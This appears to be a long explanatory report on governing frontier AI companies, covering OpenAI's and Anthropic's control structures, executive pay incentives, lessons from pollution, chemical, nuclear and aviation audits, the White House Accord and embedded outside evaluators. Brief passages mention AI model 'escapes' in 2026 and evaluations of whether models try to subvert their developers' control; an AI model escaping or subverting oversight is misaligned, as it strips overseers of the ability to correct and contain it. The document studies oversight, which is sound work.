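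The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader, with outside experts grading companies on their safety practices as well as their promises. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and chose what to measure, so the grades partly reflect its own view of what adequate safety requires.

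Both exercises predate the pauses of 2026. OpenAI ranked at or near the top of both, but this did not prevent the escapes that year. Neither exercise directly measures what a company gave up for safety. A developer could raise its score on the White House commitments by publishing more about its existing practices, without delaying a model's training or withholding a model from sale.

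## Who controls an AI company and how its leaders are paid

A few executives and directors decided on the pauses, delays and releases of 2026. One possible counterweight is therefore to change who those people are, who can remove them or how they are paid. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures for this purpose, and economists have studied similar arrangements in older industries.

Such a structure might make a company's leaders care about losses that arrive after they have left or sold their shares. It might also, separately, make someone count harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a company skips a $100 million safety test because it would bear only $50 million of the $500 million in damage the test would prevent. Suppose a new law raises the company's share to $150 million, payable in five years. A chief executive who plans to leave in two years may still skip the test,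 while an owner who expects to keep the company for decades would run it. But if the company's share stays at $50 million, even a perfectly patient owner would skip the test unless they also counted the $450 million in harm to others.

Patience also makes a distant prize more attractive. To an owner who discounts the future at 15% a year, $100 billion in ten years' time is worth about $25 billion today, compared with about $74 billion at a rate of 3%. A patient company could therefore race harder towards AGI than an impatient one, unless it also expects to bear much of the damage.

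### OpenAI's board and the people it needed

On paper, few companies have had a stronger internal counterweight to profit than OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design the structure to shield the work from market pressure.

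OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had lost its confidence. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Time attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them owned valuable equity, and the crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation above $80 billion. The directors could have insisted on their legal authority, but the company might then have lost nearly all its staff.

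Money was probably not the only motive. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation. It is also unclear whether the company put profit ahead of safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new leadership had an interest in that conclusion, but the former directors had also based their case mainly on doubts about Altman's honesty with them.

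The episode is better evidence about directors' power than about safety. Directors who ordered a long pause would face staff who held the same kind of equity and could leave just as easily. They might keep more of their staff if they could explain the danger, so they have reason to prepare that explanation before ordering a pause.

### What the OpenAI foundation kept

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions for the change. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

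OpenAI's foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must instead balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit.

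How much the rule changes depends on who applies it. At the time of the conversion, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The rule also applies only once directors recognise a decision as a safety question. A director who has not heard from the people running the tests may see a launch date as an ordinary commercial matter.

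The foundation's stake creates a further difficulty, because it might give a conscientious director a reason to keep going. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the conversion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $13 billion that it could otherwise give away. If the structure lowers OpenAI's valuation when it sells shares to the public, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

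### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they chose a different design. They left the board with ordinary duties to shareholders and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, to choose some of the directors. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO" or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, still thought something like the OpenAI crisis could happen there. The directors the trust chooses sit on the board, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive.

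Anthropic (2026) gave more details in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold 980 million of them, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). They opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq the next day. The prospectus describes five classes of share.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
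|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a class of directors who form a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
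| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the F share, so while all seven remain, any four of them control 50.1% of the general vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the F share is voted the same way as the A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock does not dilute the F share's voting power. The share lapses after the number of remaining founders falls below three, 90 days later according to Lichtenberg, or about three years later according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

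The founders' share of the votes is therefore far larger than their share of the equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion A shares, including some options. That is 9% to 13% of the company, depending on how many unexercised options one counts in the total.

### How far the trust can go

The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Shareholders elect another three, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1%. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This account is more precise than the usual news report, which credits the trust with electing four directors.

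Suppose the managers want to release a model and the trust wants a six-month delay. The trust can count on three votes, because it can replace any of its own three directors who disagree with it. The founders can count on the other three. The seventh director casts the deciding vote, and the trust cannot replace that person if the committee refuses. The founders likewise cannot remove a seventh director the trust wants to keep, unless their other powers allow it. Neither side can be sure of a majority, and the outcome may depend heavily on who held the seventh seat before the dispute began.

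The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. It influences them by choosing directors and giving advice. It may also get advance notice of some decisions. The certificate of incorporation in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

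The trust was slow to use even the powers it had. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the seat was still empty in October. The trust therefore had no majority for those five months, because it had not filled the seat. The board was split between three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees elect their own successors. At the time of the filing, one of the five places was vacant and the others were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees could take expert advice, and experience of public institutions may help them resist a determined chief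 executive. But to overrule managers on whether a model is safe, they would need to find directors who can judge the technical evidence and are willing to act on it.

People have disputed for years who could overrule the trust. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently override, change or abolish it, and Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. In October 2026, loops found no provision for this in the certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's consent even to convert its share into ordinary stock, and concluded that the provision must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

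Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. If that is right, the people most involved in building the models, who also own a lot of the stock, can remove the safeguard, though outside investors cannot do so to raise the share price. At OpenAI, a chief executive and a united staff defeated a board that was legally in the right. At Anthropic, the same kind of alliance might be able to overrule the trust without breaking any rules.

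### The case for insulating the founders

Anthropic justifies the F share by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company whose shareholders can replace the board may find it hard to refuse a takeover offer or a profitable product. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above the company's value that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

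Insulation also lets the founders give up money without giving up control. Founders normally need shares to keep their votes, but Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of theirs and still direct the F share. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. At $83 a share, a founder with about 240 million shares would have $20 billion and keep $4 billion after donating. If a safety delay lowered the price by 10%, that founder would lose $400 million and the causes they support would lose $1.6 billion. The sums are still large, but each additional billion probably matters less to someone who already has several.

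Investors may not lose money when founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. But founders of the most promising companies can demand such terms more easily, which may explain the higher returns. The figures are also not evidence that founders with this control are more careful.

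The arrangement works only if the founders remain committed to the purpose, because it protects them from shareholders who care more about safety than they do as well as from those who care too little.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this reduced near-term shareholder value. Such a warning is useful to a careful company, because shareholders who bought after reading it would struggle to claim that the company had deceived them if it later delayed an opportunity.

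In its prospectus, Anthropic does not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the document that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

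Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later the company announced the six-week training delay, which the governance documents permitted but did not require.

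### Pressure that comes from outside the shareholder vote

AI companies face pressure from their spending commitments as well as from shareholders. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within a year is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate. A company owes such payments even if a founder holds 50.1% of the vote.

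Sales also depend on new models. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. How much revenue a delay would lose depends heavily on what competitors release in the meantime. Many customers would keep using an older model if rivals had nothing much better, so a six-month delay would not necessarily lose 80% of revenue.

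The listing makes a delay easier to afford. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion from selling shares. Together these would cover three years of committed payments at the rate due over the next twelve months, even with no revenue, though the commitments grow in later years and the company has other costs. Amodei's claim that a stronger financial position makes it easier to do the right thing is therefore plausible for a pause of months, but much less so for a slowdown of many years.

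Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. Their N shares carry no ordinary vote, but Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a board vote, because it supplied computing power and could hire OpenAI's staff.

### Paying for what can be measured

Who controls a company also matters less if its leaders earn more by being hasty. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

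Suppose a manager is willing to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how she divides her time. The company asks for 25 hours on revenue and 15 on safety. An hour of revenue work is worth $1,000. Each of the first 15 hours of safety work prevents $3,000 of expected damage, and further hours prevent no more. Her week is worth 25 × $1,000 + 15 × $3,000, or $70,000, before her salary.

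Now the company adds a bonus of $100 for every hour of revenue work, which it can measure through sales. It cannot measure safety work. Each hour the manager moves from safety to revenue earns her another $100, so she moves all 15. She also works 50 hours instead of 40 because of the bonus. Her week now produces $50,000, and the company pays $5,000 of that in bonuses. The company is $25,000 worse off, even though it has more revenue and its manager works harder.

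More generally, if she earns *a* for an hour of revenue work and *b* for an hour of safety work, and finds both equally tiring, she will divide her time only when *a* equals *b*. Because the company can't measure safety, *b* is zero, so *a* must also be zero if she is to do both. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer could measure one of the tasks perfectly.

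Real managers are less extreme, and many care about safety for its own sake. Some safety work also improves the product. The model still predicts that stronger rewards for visible results draw effort away from invisible ones. Equity is a strong reward of this kind because investors see sales every quarter but not the accidents that longer testing prevented.

A company could try to measure safety and reward staff for it, but they would then work to improve the measure, much as Anthropic's early testing schedule led its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the tasks between people instead. The sales team can earn bonuses while safety staff earn a flat salary and have the authority to stop a release. The trust follows the same logic, since its members judge something hard to measure and have little financial stake in the result. At most AI companies,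 though, safety researchers own equity like everyone else.

The example assumed that the company would suffer all the damage itself. If it bore only a fifth, an hour of safety work would be worth $600 to the company, less than an hour of revenue work. The company would then want to pay the bonus even though it makes the safety work disappear. Better pay design helps a company that cares about safety and has set the wrong incentives by mistake, but it doesn't give an indifferent company a reason to care.

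### What happens when pay has a longer horizon

Shareholders of US companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies that adopt such proposals may already be better managed than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) compared proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, from a sample of 808. Whether a proposal gets 50.5% or 49.5% of the vote is close to chance, so the companies in the two groups should otherwise be similar.

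Companies where proposals for longer-term pay narrowly passed became more valuable and later performed better. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with stakeholders such as employees, communities and the environment. This is some of the best evidence that longer-term pay can change a company's behaviour, though it strictly applies only to companies where the vote was close.

It also suggests that the two achievements overlap. A patient company treats its neighbours better because their goodwill eventually benefits it. But because these investments raised the companies' value, they provide little evidence about harm that never affects the company itself. A frontier developer with a ten-year horizon has good reason to avoid an accident that would ruin its reputation in year three, but less reason to worry about a risk spread across the world that nobody could trace to its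 product.

Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) studied the opposite case in *Equity Vesting and Investment*. Executives often receive shares that they can sell only after several years, when the shares vest. An executive about to sell has reason to care about this quarter's share price. A grant made years earlier usually determines the vesting date, so the date is unlikely to reflect the company's current investment opportunities.

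The researchers found that growth in research and capital spending fell in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. In a 2013 working-paper version, growth in research spending was lower by 37% of its average when vesting equity was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th. The amount vesting in a quarter isn't random in the way the result of a close vote is, but a lack of good projects can't easily explain the fall, because boards would have had to foresee that lack years earlier, when they granted the equity.

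For an AI company, the direction of the effect is uncertain. Training the next model is a long-term investment, so a short-sighted executive might cut capability research as well as safety research. A rushed launch is the more likely danger, because it raises sales and the share price immediately, while any damage comes later.

Anthropic's listing will provide a test of the pattern that Edmans and colleagues found. According to The Tech Portal, most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling and the founders up to 365, although other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The main restrictions therefore end around May and November 2027. If Anthropic shortens its tests or brings launches forward just before those dates, that would fit the pattern, but one company and two dates could not prove it.

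### Owners who do not sell

Foundations have controlled large companies for decades, especially in Denmark, where examples include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did and replaced managers less often. Their companies borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer.

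A founder who gives a company to a foundation may already run it cautiously, so foundation ownership may not have caused all of these differences. Still, the evidence fits what we would expect of an owner with no plans to sell. It applies most directly to OpenAI, whose foundation owns a large stake. Anthropic's trust has voting power like such a foundation's but no claim on the profits.

Long-lived owners can also intervene forcefully. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, fell out with the company's board because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market. The chair and six other directors left. A foundation like this can replace most of a board, which is more than Anthropic's trust can be sure of doing, but here it did so to make the company more competitive.

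Charitable ownership does not prevent harm to outsiders either. A foundation owns about 94% of the German engineering group Bosch, and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Bosch supplied engine-control technology that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 it accepted a €90 million fine for failing in its duty of supervision. The people who breathed the fumes had no say in how Bosch was run. One case cannot show whether foundation-owned firms do more or less harm than others, and Thomsen and colleagues measured longevity and financial caution, not harm to outsiders.

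### Who can enforce a public purpose

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Only shareholders can sue if directors fail to do this, and they need to own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The law explicitly exempts directors from any duty to the people who would benefit from the stated purpose. If directors make an informed decision and have no personal interest in it, a court will accept almost any balance that a sensible person could approve.

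The law thus permits directors to protect outsiders at shareholders' expense, but rarely requires them to. This permission helps directors who already want to be careful, as the Twitter example suggests. A shareholder who wants more caution could sue, but would have to show that the board failed to balance the interests at all, not just that it balanced them badly.

The purpose is also hard to measure. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its managers could sincerely cite that to justify either a delay or a faster release that might cure diseases sooner. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may not even ask the right questions about public benefit. Anthropic told investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which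 the Los Angeles Times took as a reason for scepticism. The sentence confirms that the purpose is not an enforceable promise, although lawyers put similar sentences in every prospectus.

The public benefit corporations already on the stock market offer little precedent for Anthropic. They include the spectacle maker Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none sells a product that its own managers think could cause a global catastrophe.

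One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that two attorneys general, who answer to the public rather than to shareholders, can hold the company to the terms they negotiated. They have this role because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity and has no such agreement. Ortutay reports Gadinis' view that publicity may do as much as the formal structure, since a listed company has to answer many more questions. But investors will ask most of them, mainly about risks to their own money.

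## Outside auditors and industry self-policing

A board that can halt a release still depends on managers to tell it what has gone wrong. A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the company's claims, gives the board another source. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

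### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported the readings. Under the court's safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

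Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards did little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, and nearly three-quarters of their readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were above the limit.

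The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
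- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported pollution readings as within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives.

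About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

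The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It took severe action, such as threatening closure or cutting off electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a penalty.

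Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because plants received all four together and the sample was too small to test them separately. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy.

The changes probably also depend on one another. Suppose a factory offers its auditor 5,000 rupees for a clean report. If a false report has a one-in-five chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor 40,000 rupees of future work, lying has an expected cost of 8,000 rupees, so the auditor refuses. Without re-measurement, the auditor runs no risk of exposure and takes the money. With re-measurement but no random assignment, an honest auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one, which could easily cost more than the 3,000 rupees the auditor expects to save by refusing the bribe. A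 higher fee alone gives the auditor no reason to tell the truth.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. Their study covered only two years, and they note that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors whose work they check.

### Two industries that policed themselves

An industry can also organise its own inspections, and its firms have a shared reason to do so when an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe, and the public increasingly sees frontier AI that way.

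The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the trade association promised to follow codes of good practice, but for the first decade no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel those that fell short. King and Lenox's 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than the others, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

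Members could point to real progress because the whole industry was becoming cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Similarly, if AI companies that sign a safety pledge become more careful, the pledge may not be the reason unless they improve faster than companies that did not sign.

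King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes three ways it can fail. In adverse selection, the worst performers join because they have the most to gain from a reassuring badge. In moral hazard, a member can relax once it has the badge. In free riding, companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work that earns it.

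The association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. According to a government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the reform. He argues that effective programmes rely on an outside threat, from campaigners or possible regulation, and usually on third-party checks.

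Self-policing by American nuclear operators involved both an outside threat and inspections from the start. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are not public, but the operators' chief executives learn them in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer has considered the grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

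Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a case that shows how much the inspectors needed this backing. For years they criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed it after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the closure, the institute told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

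The nuclear evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Every American operator joined the institute, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the later improvement in safety was due to peer inspection. Utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than AI companies do. Most were regional monopolies that could recover safety costs from their customers, and closing a plant for repairs did not put them behind a competitor.

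### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to examine everything and the manufacturers know their designs best.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX while losing orders to a rival Airbus model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the new plane, so it had a strong reason to present the MAX as almost unchanged. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. In 2020 a US House committee published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with delegated authority who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

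The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Public officials can come under commercial pressure too, so replacing a company's inspectors with government inspectors does not fully solve the problem. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

Regulators of frontier AI are in a similar position to the FAA, since nearly all the people who best understand a new model work for its developer. The Boeing survey also suggests that an outside auditor should be able to talk privately to staff, who may know about a problem long before it appears in any document.

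### What AI companies have agreed to

These cases raise the same practical questions about any audit: who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately brought in embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposed. The table compares these arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

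| | Gujarat after the reform | White House Accord | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays | A lottery picks and a central fund pays | The company hires the auditor | The company picks, but evaluators should not depend on it financially | The company picks, with rules on disclosing conflicts of interest |
| What the auditor can see | Emissions, at three visits a year | Not specified | Internal tools and staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff |
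| Who reads the result | The regulator | A committee of the board | The public, after narrow redactions | The public, after redactions |
| What a bad result can bring | Fines or closure | Oversight by the board committee | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

### The White House Accord

Trump described the Accord as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord is one page long and voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it provides for no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Like early Responsible Care, it is a set of promises made under public pressure with no formal sanction. Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

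The signatories did not agree on dates until 3 December, more than two months after signing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

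The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law had already set the limits, and the auditor only had to measure emissions against them. A company that writes its own standard can set it low enough to pass an honest audit. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. These meetings might raise the standards over time or settle them at a level that every member already meets.

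Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do it, but the question is a good one. In Gujarat, a second team checked the auditors by re-measuring a fifth of the readings. For AI, a second evaluator might repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, with neither knowing in advance which tests would be repeated.

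### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement goes well beyond the Accord. In October the company gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

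METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These rights may have been hard to win. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

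METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The working conditions are similar, but Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. In the United States, national banks pay fees to the agency that employs the examiners, much as Gujarat's auditors were paid from a central fund.

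Financial independence therefore solves only part of the problem. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its models, and one that embarrasses the developer may lose that access or find other companies less willing to grant it. This gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors had when factories could choose whom to hire. The pressure is probably weaker for METR, because its influence depends on its reputation for independence and because Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report.

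### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, but the programme that began in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

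Access to staff is the most disputed term. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

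Assessors are also limited in what they can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a safety test short. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee with a concern first has to trust the company to handle it properly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

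The four also vary in how independent they are. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even so, an assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

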